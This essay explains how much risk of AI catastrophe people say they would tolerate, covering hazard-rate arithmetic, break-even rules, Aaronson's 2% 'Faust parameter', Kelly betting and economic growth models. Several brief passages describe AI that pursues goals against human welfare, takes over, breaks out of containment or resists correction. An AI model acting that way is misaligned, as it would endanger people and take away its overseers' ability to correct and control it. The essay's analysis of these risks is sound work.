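# How much risk of AI catastrophe is tolerable: thresholds of 1% to 10% and the cost of delay

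## What a tolerable-risk threshold is and the arithmetic it needs

A tolerable-risk threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would still build it. Some writers would accept a 1% to 10% chance that AI destroys humanity in return for the wealth, medicine and knowledge it might bring. Others think slowing AI down is the greater danger, and still others think even 1% is thousands of times too high. In a set of slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) called the choice "the Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who directed the making of the first atomic bomb. He imagined that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year if nothing went wrong, but carried a small one-time chance of killing everyone. He asked whether anyone should develop it, and whether the acceptable risk would be 1% or 10%.

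### Why some researchers worry

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), argues that engineers can in principle, and may soon, build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Unless they align its goals closely with human values, it may develop quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Häggström supports this second claim partly with the theory that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that staying in operation and gathering resources helps achieve almost any final goal. He also cites experiments in which present-day systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) adds another route to catastrophe, in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon. Experts disagree about how likely any of this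 is. More than 100 of them contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by ASIS, some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

### Accepting a risk and expecting one

A threshold is the highest risk someone would accept, whereas a risk estimate, which people in the field call p(doom), is how much risk they think there is. The two are easy to confuse, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), had to correct readers who had taken his threshold of 2% for a forecast. A decision needs both numbers. Someone with a threshold of 5% who thinks the risk is 1% should favour going ahead, and someone with the same threshold who thinks the risk is 20% should not. Moral argument won't settle their disagreement, because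 it is about machines and institutions rather than how much risk is acceptable.

Estimates of this kind are judgements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Axios, calls such figures gut feeling. They can still be useful. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) treats the probability of an existential disaster as how strongly a reasonable observer would believe in it on present evidence. In this sense, even an empty cave is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it.

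Thresholds can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, recommends that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It criticises one company for ruling out "severe harm" without defining the phrase.

### What counts as the catastrophe

An existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's standard definition, is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Human extinction is one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches advanced technology, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), gives the example of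 a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live afterwards have bad lives.

A disaster can also be immense without being existential. Derek Parfit, a philosopher whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. He supposed that most people believe the opposite. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could permanently lose any real say over their future through slow institutional change, with no sudden disaster.

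These distinctions can change whether a risk counts as tolerable. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and the chance of a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive at 7%. The risk would then be below a 5% threshold for extinction alone, but above a 5% threshold for existential catastrophe.

### A percentage needs a unit

"A 1% risk" could mean a risk humanity takes only once, or a risk per year, per century or per model released. The figure is usable only if we know which event and what period it covers. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, specified both when he put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, according to The New Indian Express (*'AI could kill us by decade-end'*, 2026).

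To convert between units one needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it h per year and cut the years into short slices of length Δ. Humanity gets through each slice with probability 1 − hΔ, and it gets through all of them with the product of those probabilities. As the slices shrink, the product over T years approaches e^(−hT). If the hazard changes from year to year, the total H of all the yearly hazards takes the place of hT, and the probability of catastrophe at some point in the period is

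P = 1 − e^(−H).

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a case in which AI carries a 1% risk each year and society runs it for 40 years. H is then 0.4, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 33%. Adding the annual risks would give 40%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the previous years.

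The same 1% looks very different as the unit changes:

| Hazard, if it stays constant | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per century | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% per year | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% per month | 11% | 70% | 99% |

The monthly row resembles a real proposal. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. One company that stayed at that cap for a year would create a risk of about 11%. Three companies at the cap would create a risk of about 30%, if their hazards add up. The formula H = −ln(1 − P) converts a probability back into a hazard, so someone who would tolerate a total risk of 1% over 40 years can accept a hazard of only about 0.025% a year.

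Häggström warns that a developer who accepts a 2% risk of catastrophe for one new model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. If all the releases instead share one underlying danger, such as a training method that either works or does not, each safe release is some evidence that the method works, and the total risk climbs more slowly.

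The effect of slowing AI down depends on whether risk comes with time or with progress. Gan distinguishes the risk of keeping a model of a given ability in use, which builds up each month, from the risk of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much stronger it is. Spreading the same progress over more years increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

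### The break-even rule

Suppose that the future without advanced AI has value V0, that the future with AI has value V1 if all goes well, and that the catastrophe has value zero. Building AI then gives V1 with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. Its expected value, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is (1 − p) × V1. Going ahead is the better bet if

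(1 − p) × V1 > V0,

and the two sides are equal at the break-even risk

p* = 1 − V0/V1.

When applying this rule, Jones includes economic growth in the two values, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes years of life.

A hypothetical society scores its future at 100 without AI, 125 with AI that works, and 0 after an AI catastrophe. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, building AI has an expected value of 112.5, so the society should build it. At a 30% risk, the expected value is 87.5, so the society should not. The break-even risk is 1 − 100/125, or 20%.

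Small gains from AI are enough to justify the thresholds in dispute. Under the rule, a break-even risk of 1% implies that the future with AI is about 1% better than the future without it, and a break-even risk of 10% implies that it is about 11% better. AI enthusiasts usually promise much larger gains. Anyone who believes them and still wants a 1% threshold must think either that the extra wealth adds little to the value of a life or that the decision should rest on something besides expected value.

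Setting the value of a catastrophe at zero is also an assumption. If its value is VC instead, the break-even risk becomes (V1 − V0)/(V1 − VC). If AI leads to a lasting tyranny, which the invented society scores at −50 because it considers this worse than nobody being alive, its threshold drops from 20% to 14%. If the bad outcome is a poorer but bearable world that it scores at 40, the threshold rises to 29%.

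Background risk, the danger people face anyway from ageing, disease, war and pandemics, lowers V0. Bostrom insists that humanity is choosing between two risky paths. Suppose the score of 100 left out a 10% chance that some other disaster ends everything. V0 is then 90, and the break-even risk rises to 28%, provided AI would remove the other danger. If the danger remains with AI in place, V1 also falls by a tenth, to 112.5, and the break-even risk returns to 20%. The risk of nuclear war or pandemics therefore raises the tolerable risk from AI only to the extent that AI would make them less likely.

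The break-even risk may differ from the risk a person finds tolerable. The rule compares building AI now with never building it, and Jones notes that waiting until AI is safer may be better than either. He also notes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse and would set a lower limit.

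### What goes into the two values

Four ideas do most of the work when people fill in V0 and V1.

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, much of AI's potential benefit is longer life for people who would otherwise die of old age or disease, and much of its potential harm is their early death.

Under the impersonal view, people whose existence depends on what we do now also count. The loss from extinction then includes every later generation, so it can be far greater than the loss of everyone alive today.

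Risk aversion (γ) measures how quickly extra consumption, or extra years of life, loses value as a person has more of it. In Jones's model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being when γ = 1. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, no matter how much consumption grows.

Discounting reduces the weight of future benefits at a set rate per year. At 3% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same benefit today.

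### Expected deaths and very small probabilities

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies of this cause and one in which everybody does. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

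He nevertheless declines to rule out a one-in-a-million risk on that ground alone. Expected-value calculations give strange results when a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. His larger estimates, which include space settlement and minds running on computers, yield trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10^(−30). Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took the sums literally could never cross one. The difficulty resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Very small probabilities are also hard to trust. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that when an analysis puts the chance of a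 disaster at almost nothing, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may well be larger.

None of this is a reason to distrust expected values at 1% or 10%. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a 10% chance of extinction "a normal probability", the kind people reason about all the time. The post reports that when people who work in AI safety were asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, none of them said one in a sextillion, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%.

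## Stating the number: Aaronson's 2% and what it covers

Aaronson's 2% is probably the best-known figure that anyone has named as a tolerable risk from AI. It dates from February 2023, when he was spending a year at OpenAI working on ways to make its products safer. People were writing to him to say that OpenAI and its rivals were gambling with humanity's future. He replied in *Should GPT exist?* with a new term, the "Faust parameter", named after the scholar of legend who trades his soul to the devil for knowledge. The parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

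The answers Aaronson had in mind included the true quantum theory of gravity, an account of what came before the Big Bang, and an explanation of consciousness. The trade does not include longer lives or faster economic growth. Humanity would run the risk once and get all the answers. Aaronson set no time limit and did not say what he counted as an existential catastrophe.

People who repeat the number tend to change the terms of the bargain. Häggström restates it as a policy rule that a probability of extinction below 2% is not a good enough reason to halt AI development. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described it as a chance of destroying all life on Earth in return for a paradise where superintelligence meets every need and answers every big question. A paradise ought to be worth a bigger risk than answers alone, so someone could sensibly accept 2% for the paradise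 but not for the answers.

Aaronson wanted language models in the world mainly out of curiosity. He also thought that people who fight a frightening technology can do great harm while feeling sure they are saving the world, citing the campaign against nuclear power. Long before modern AI, he was pessimistic about civilisation and worried about climate change, war and the decline of liberal democracy. He wanted to see whether AI could help with these problems, though he said he did not know if it could.

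Curiosity explains why he would pay something for the answers. His pessimism helps his case only if AI would actually reduce the other dangers.

### A limit that readers took for a forecast

The second commenter on the post accepted Aaronson's limit but thought his position was inconsistent, arguing that no reasonable person could put the chance of doom from AI below about 30%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among those who took the 2% for a forecast, and he asked Aaronson why he thought the probability was "merely" 2%.

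Aaronson answered in March 2023 that he had never said so, and that any estimate would depend heavily on how the question was phrased. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He expected AI to play some part in any future catastrophe because it would be part of everything people do. So he narrowed the question to whether the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He put that probability at about 2%, the same figure as his limit. He gave a similar or higher probability that the race would play a central role in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

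These numbers don't obviously fit together. Suppose that threats such as war and climate change carry a 10% chance of ending humanity this century. If AI adds two percentage points of risk and removes two, the total is 10% with or without AI, and humanity gets the answers to the great questions with no added risk. If the Faust parameter is a limit on the net change in risk, then proceeding falls well within it.

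If the limit instead applies to the risk that AI itself creates, Aaronson was already at the most he would accept. He was arguably past it, because his estimate covered only extinction, while his limit covers every kind of existential catastrophe. He did not say in either post which reading he intended. He may not have meant the figures to be read this closely, since he said in *Quips are what I've got* that he had no belief system for deciding questions such as whether AI progress should pause.

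Aaronson has since become more worried. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI may kill everyone, and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that sufficiently powerful AI would do so. In a post with the same title, Aaronson wrote that he was still much less confident of doom than they were. He doubted that an AI's goals would be as independent of its abilities as they believe, and suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI trying to take over the world. But he was now convinced that governments needed "a more cautious approach", and he wished he had reached that view earlier. In the comments he backed more safety and transparency regulation and more research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

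Aaronson (2026) gave no new Faust parameter in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, but a higher estimate of the danger was enough to make him more cautious. He recalled that twenty years ago, people who found an AI takeover implausible used to say there would be plenty of warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring with each other to hack websites.

### Other people's numbers

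Few people state outright what percentage risk they would tolerate. Häggström declines to, saying only that his threshold is far above 10^(−30) and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

The highest figure from a prominent writer is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He wrote that if someone could build a powerful AGI that carried out a "pivotal" engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it". By "pivotal" he meant that the task would stop anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

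Yudkowsky thinks that on the present course everyone will almost certainly die, so the future without such a machine is worth very little to him. If humanity's chance of surviving without it were 5%, and success made the future secure, the break-even risk of extinction would be 95%. A 50% limit is strict by comparison, and it also applies to a much milder event than extinction, since a disaster that killed one billion people would leave about seven billion alive. He added that anyone who could reduce the danger below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort.

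*Quick polls on AGI doom*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can, asked for the lowest probability of doom at which developing AGI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people replied, far too few to generalize from. One participant answered 80%, expecting "doom" to be mostly an AI takeover without harsh rule, in which people would still get help with poverty and ageing. This participant also wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI.

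The hypothetical society in the previous section scores 100 without AI and 125 with AI that works. A threshold as high as 80% fits those scores if the "doomed" future scores about 94, which is hardly worse than having no AI. Most people who took the poll did not count a peaceful loss of control as doom.

Another participant rejected the question. This person wrote that choosing a percentage amounts to choosing how much of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation, and that a million deaths and a billion are both "monstrous". Someone replied that billions of people may die in the coming decades without AGI, and that other dangers could also end humanity. The objector also argued that nobody may take such a risk unilaterally, an objection that applies at any percentage.

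Two blog readers have given their own numbers. The reader who thought Aaronson was offering paradise would accept a risk of less than 2%, and guessed that his company's technology chief would accept 5% to 10%, "which is insane". A person replying to Häggström on his newsletter would accept 1% for a chance to cure people now alive, and would consider 20%. These are passing remarks, useful mainly for showing how much the event and the reward can differ between people who give similar percentages.

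| Who | Stated level | Event | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | "might be as high as 0.02" | Existential catastrophe | Answers to humanity's greatest questions, in one trade |
| Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* | "less than fifty percent" | More than one billion deaths | One AGI that removes the danger from others |
| Median in *Quick polls on AGI doom* | 1% is already unacceptable | Doom, as each person defines it | Developing AGI |
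| One participant in the same poll | 80% is unacceptable | Doom, mostly a mild loss of control | Developing AGI, then pausing |
| Reader of Astral Codex Ten | "well south of 2%, but probably north of 0" | Destruction of all life on Earth | A paradise run by superintelligence |
| Reader of Häggström | "would absolutely accept 1%" | AI catastrophe | A chance to cure people now alive |

### Never bet everything

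Scott Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power, and agreed that a world where nobody ever tries to build AI would be "pretty depressing". But in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, he objected to the size of the stake. He based this objection on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to put on a favourable bet.

A gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin flip once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything every day gives the highest average fortune. After five such bets the average is about $7,600, but there is a 76% chance that the gambler has nothing. After fifty, the chance of having anything left is less than one in a million. The average is still very high because the gambler has about 10^18 dollars if every guess is right.

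Kelly's solution is to choose the fraction f of one's money that makes it grow fastest over a long run of bets. A win multiplies the fortune by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, the average growth in the logarithm of the fortune is

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f),

which is greatest at f = 2p − 1. For p = 0.75 that means betting half each time, and the fortune then grows by about 14% a bet in the long run. At f = 1 the last term is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A single loss ends the game, however good the odds were.

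Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets that have occasionally gone wrong, as with leaded petrol and thalidomide. Society mostly recovered because it had risked only a small part of what it had, whereas a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. Ten ventures like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, would probably leave a few people dead in accidents and everyone else safe and rich. If ten ventures like AI had the same odds, people would survive to enjoy unimaginable abundance only if all ten went well, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

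The comparison is right on the most important point, that nobody can recover a lost civilisation. It is a weaker guide to how much risk to take, because the 1 in 1,024 figure comes from the even odds Alexander assumed for the example. At Aaronson's 2%, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten such ventures. Several of Alexander's readers complained that he had assumed his conclusion, and that opponents of nuclear power had once been just as sure that theirs was the exceptional case.

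A deeper objection is that the best bet depends on what the gambler values. If every extra dollar is worth as much as the last (linear utility), staking everything each time gives the highest expected utility, even with near-certain ruin. The Kelly bet maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, for whom each doubling is worth the same. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* criticises the common defence that the rule follows simply from the bets being repeated. Another of Alexander's readers replied that Kelly's formula assumes nothing about utility and only maximises growth. That is true of the formula, but a person still needs a reason to prefer the fastest long-run growth to the highest average.

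Some people do accept the linear view. *Fermi Paradox and the St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether repeatedly playing double or nothing would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried said it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* quotes his colleague Caroline Ellison as saying that most people don't bet everything because their utility is more like a logarithmic function of their wealth.

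Logarithmic utility does not help in choosing between 1% and 10%. If losing civilisation is like having zero wealth, the loss is infinitely bad, and no finite benefit can justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. Alexander does not want to go that far. He notes that the first vaccination must have carried some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he does not think it was a mistake. Allowing that exception means giving extinction a finite value, as the break-even rule does, and the tolerable probability then depends on how good the alternatives are. Kelly's rule gives the share of their money a gambler should bet, but with AI we may have to bet everything, which leaves the question of what odds would be good enough.

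One of Alexander's readers denied that the share is fixed. The reader argued that AI research consists of many projects, and that Kelly's advice would be to do some, see how they turn out, and then do more or less accordingly. That is good advice as long as each project risks only part of the stake and developers can learn something about later projects from the early ones. Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI Ruin* is that the second condition fails. Developers can learn a lot from systems too weak to kill everyone, but they have to get the first really dangerous system right on the first try, and new problems may appear at that level.

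Others pointed out that humanity, unlike a gambler, cannot leave the casino. Someone who will be murdered tomorrow unless they can buy a $2,000 plane ticket may be right to bet everything tonight. Whether humanity is in that position depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. One reader went further and called refusing AI the real 100% bet, which is an overstatement because a society that refuses AI this year can reverse that decision next year.

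### Many small risks

Alexander's ten ventures are a dramatic version of Häggström's warning about accepting the same small risk with every new model. If each release carries an independent risk r, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − r)^n, which falls below half once n exceeds ln(0.5)/ln(1 − r).

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | Survival falls below half at release |
|---|---|---|
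| 1% | 90% | 69 |
| 2% | 82% | 35 |
| 10% | 35% | 7 |

Five companies that each released two such models a year would reach the 35th release in three and a half years. At 10% per release, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass 50% within the first year.

The sums assume that every release carries the same, independent risk. If better safety methods halved the risk each time, starting from 2%, the total risk would never reach 4%, however many models followed. But stronger models may be more dangerous. If the risk started at 0.1% and doubled with each release, the chance of survival would fall below half at the tenth.

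*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that because risks accumulate, we should accept no extinction risk at all unless AI lowers the total risk or the alternative is a fate worse than extinction. People who accept a good argument for taking the risk today will accept another tomorrow, and eventually they will lose. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving every round is about one in 80 million. A commenter replied that successful AI is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it might make the world safe enough that no further draws are needed. Yudkowsky's pivotal task is meant to have this effect, whereas an ordinary new chatbot leaves its makers' rivals free to build the next one.

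Repeatedly accepting a 2% risk of catastrophe can be rational. If each release carried that risk but made the future about 2% more valuable, 35 releases would roughly double the future's value and halve the chance of having it, leaving its expected value about the same. Someone who cares only about expected value could keep accepting the risk indefinitely. Aaronson's bargain doesn't justify this, because he accepts 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which humanity can learn only once. He would have no reason to accept another 2% for the same answers when the next model came out.

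His figure therefore makes most sense as a budget for all AI development. With a total of 2%, the chances of surviving each release must multiply to at least 98%. Split evenly over 35 releases, the budget allows about 0.06% each, or roughly one in 1,700. If one release uses up 1.5%, about 0.5% remains for all the others, even if that release causes no catastrophe. Once the budget is gone, developers have to stop or find a way to proceed without adding risk. All developers would have to share the same 2%, since five companies that each took 2% would together create a risk of nearly 10%.

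## Deriving a threshold from economic growth

Aaronson named his 2% without calculating it. Economists have tried to derive such a figure from how much richer AI would make people and how much people value staying alive. The best-known attempt is the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones wanted to see which inputs matter. He did not claim to settle whether AI should go ahead, because nobody can measure some of those inputs precisely.

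### Running AI until life is too valuable to risk

In the simpler of Jones's two versions, society has an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs. Each year of running it carries a hazard δ of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years, T, to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the risk and growth arrive at once. Either everyone dies, or everyone lives from then on at the higher consumption level, with no further growth.

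Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, of a year of life with consumption c, and let death count as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT) and c0 is consumption today.

Another year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Running AI for longer makes sense while the gain exceeds the loss. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the condition

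δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Society should stop when v = g/δ, where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate do not affect this condition because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

For the United States, Jones starts from a common estimate that the remaining life of a 40-year-old with 40 years to live is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

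If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, g/δ is 10. AI should then run until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How rich that is depends on γ. Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1,

and sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. If today's consumption counts as 1, then v = 6 + ln c when γ = 1, and it reaches 10 only when people consume almost 55 times as much as now. When γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when they consume 1.57 times as much.

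| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years AI runs | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

At 10% growth, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

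The 33% has become the most quoted result, but when γ = 1 the total risk the rule accepts depends heavily on the yearly risk. Jones says the yearly figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". At 0.5% a year the rule accepts a total risk of 50%, because society runs the safer AI for 140 years. At 1.5% a year the total is under 10%. The total varies much less when γ is higher. Whatever the growth rate and yearly risk, the rule never accepts a total above about 5.4% with γ = 2 or about 2.9% with γ = 3.

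In the simple version, all economic growth also comes from AI, since consumption stops growing once the AI is off. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a 2024 post for the effective altruism community, Tom Houlden instead let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. In one case with γ just above 1, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from 31% to 14%. In another, AI was no longer worth running. AI is less worthwhile here because it adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because extinction also destroys the growth that would have happened without AI. For higher γ the change was small.

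### One gamble at the start

In Jones's second version, which is closer to the question people usually ask, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a single immediate risk of extinction. The acceptable risk is the break-even risk from the first section, 1 − V0/V1, with the value of each future calculated from consumption and length of life.

In Jones's model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. People die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the death rate raises the effective rate to 2%. The 1% discount rate fits either someone who ignores future people and discounts at 1%, or someone who counts them fully, discounts at 2% and expects a birth rate of 1%.

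When γ = 2, a year of life has utility 7 − 1/c. The constant 7, added up over the whole future at 2%, comes to 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall 1/c shrinks as consumption grows, so its total is 1 divided by the effective discount rate plus the growth rate:

V0 = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

V1 = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, for an AI that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

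| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because an average American today already has a utility of 6 and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9. Ordinary growth of 2% a year will deliver much of this improvement without AI, only later. Infinite wealth therefore raises the value of the future from 325 to just 350, so the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is below 25/350, or 7.1%.

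If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes γ is above 1.

Because utility has an upper limit, even explosive growth justifies only a small risk. At γ = 2, an AI that raised growth from 2% to 3% would justify a risk of 1.5%, and one that raised it to 30% would justify 6.3%. People who expect explosive growth and people who expect a modest boost should therefore both set thresholds below 10%.

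### Longer lives and less discounting

Halving the death rate changes the answer far more than any amount of wealth does. At γ = 2 the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of the future with AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Nearly all of this comes from the extra years of life. If AI halved the death rate and added nothing to growth, the break-even risk would still be 26%.

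A tenth television adds little for someone who already has nine, but another year of life is worth about as much as the year before. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. People can die of cancer or of AI, so curing cancer can offset some of the risk from AI. At γ = 1.01, extra wealth is still worth a great deal, so the values in the last two columns of the table start high. By γ = 2, it adds so little compared with the extra years of life that raising γ to 3 lowers those values by only about three percentage points.

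The size of the effect depends on the discount rate. Life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, but many of the extra years are far in the future. At Jones's rates, the discounted length of a life rises only from 50 years to 67. A planner who didn't discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50% to double the length of life. Bostrom's calculation, discussed in the next section, starts from the same benefit but leaves out economic growth.

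Jones then gives the distant future more weight by lowering the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the break-even risk at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. The break-even risk drops because extinction would now destroy a future that counts for much more, while wealth would improve each year of it only a little. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%.

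The 91% figure depends partly on endless population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and his low discount rate gives enormous weight to the extra people. In his second example, a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so the population doubles once and then stays constant. Longer lives still justify a large risk in this case, but the acceptable level falls from 91% to 50%.

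The acceptable risk also depends on how one chooses to value additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI doubles the rate of population growth from 1% to 2%. In its model, the acceptable risk is 52% if every extra person adds as much value as the last, but 8% if each adds less than the one before, as extra consumption does.

### Why Growiec and Prettner get 0.28%

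Using almost the same method, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a far stricter limit. They compare a world in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions and growth reaches 30%. The discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. If the AI's goals turn out to conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. The planner in their model accepts this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (The paper prints "0.0028%" in one place, a slip for 0.0028.)

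They also consider an AI that begins with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change, and so causes extinction 50 years later. The planner accepts about a 1.2% chance of this, between four and five times the risk accepted for immediate extinction. With discounting at 3% a year, the first 50 years carry 78% of the weight of an endless future, so the late catastrophe destroys only 22% of the value. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept AI only if it were at least 196 years away. This follows from the same calculation, because everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total weight. When the yearly hazard keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never chooses AI.

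Most of these inputs should lead Growiec and Prettner to tolerate more risk than Jones does. They assume that AI brings three times as much growth, and their γ is lower than the values of 2 or 3 that produce his low estimates of tolerable risk. Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% at γ = 1.5.

The gap comes from how they value a year of life. Jones chooses ū to match what Americans appear to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner use no such constant and instead measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, the least a person can survive on. They give life at subsistence a value of zero, the same as death. Their results for γ = 1 imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With Jones's figure of $40,000 a year for consumption, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

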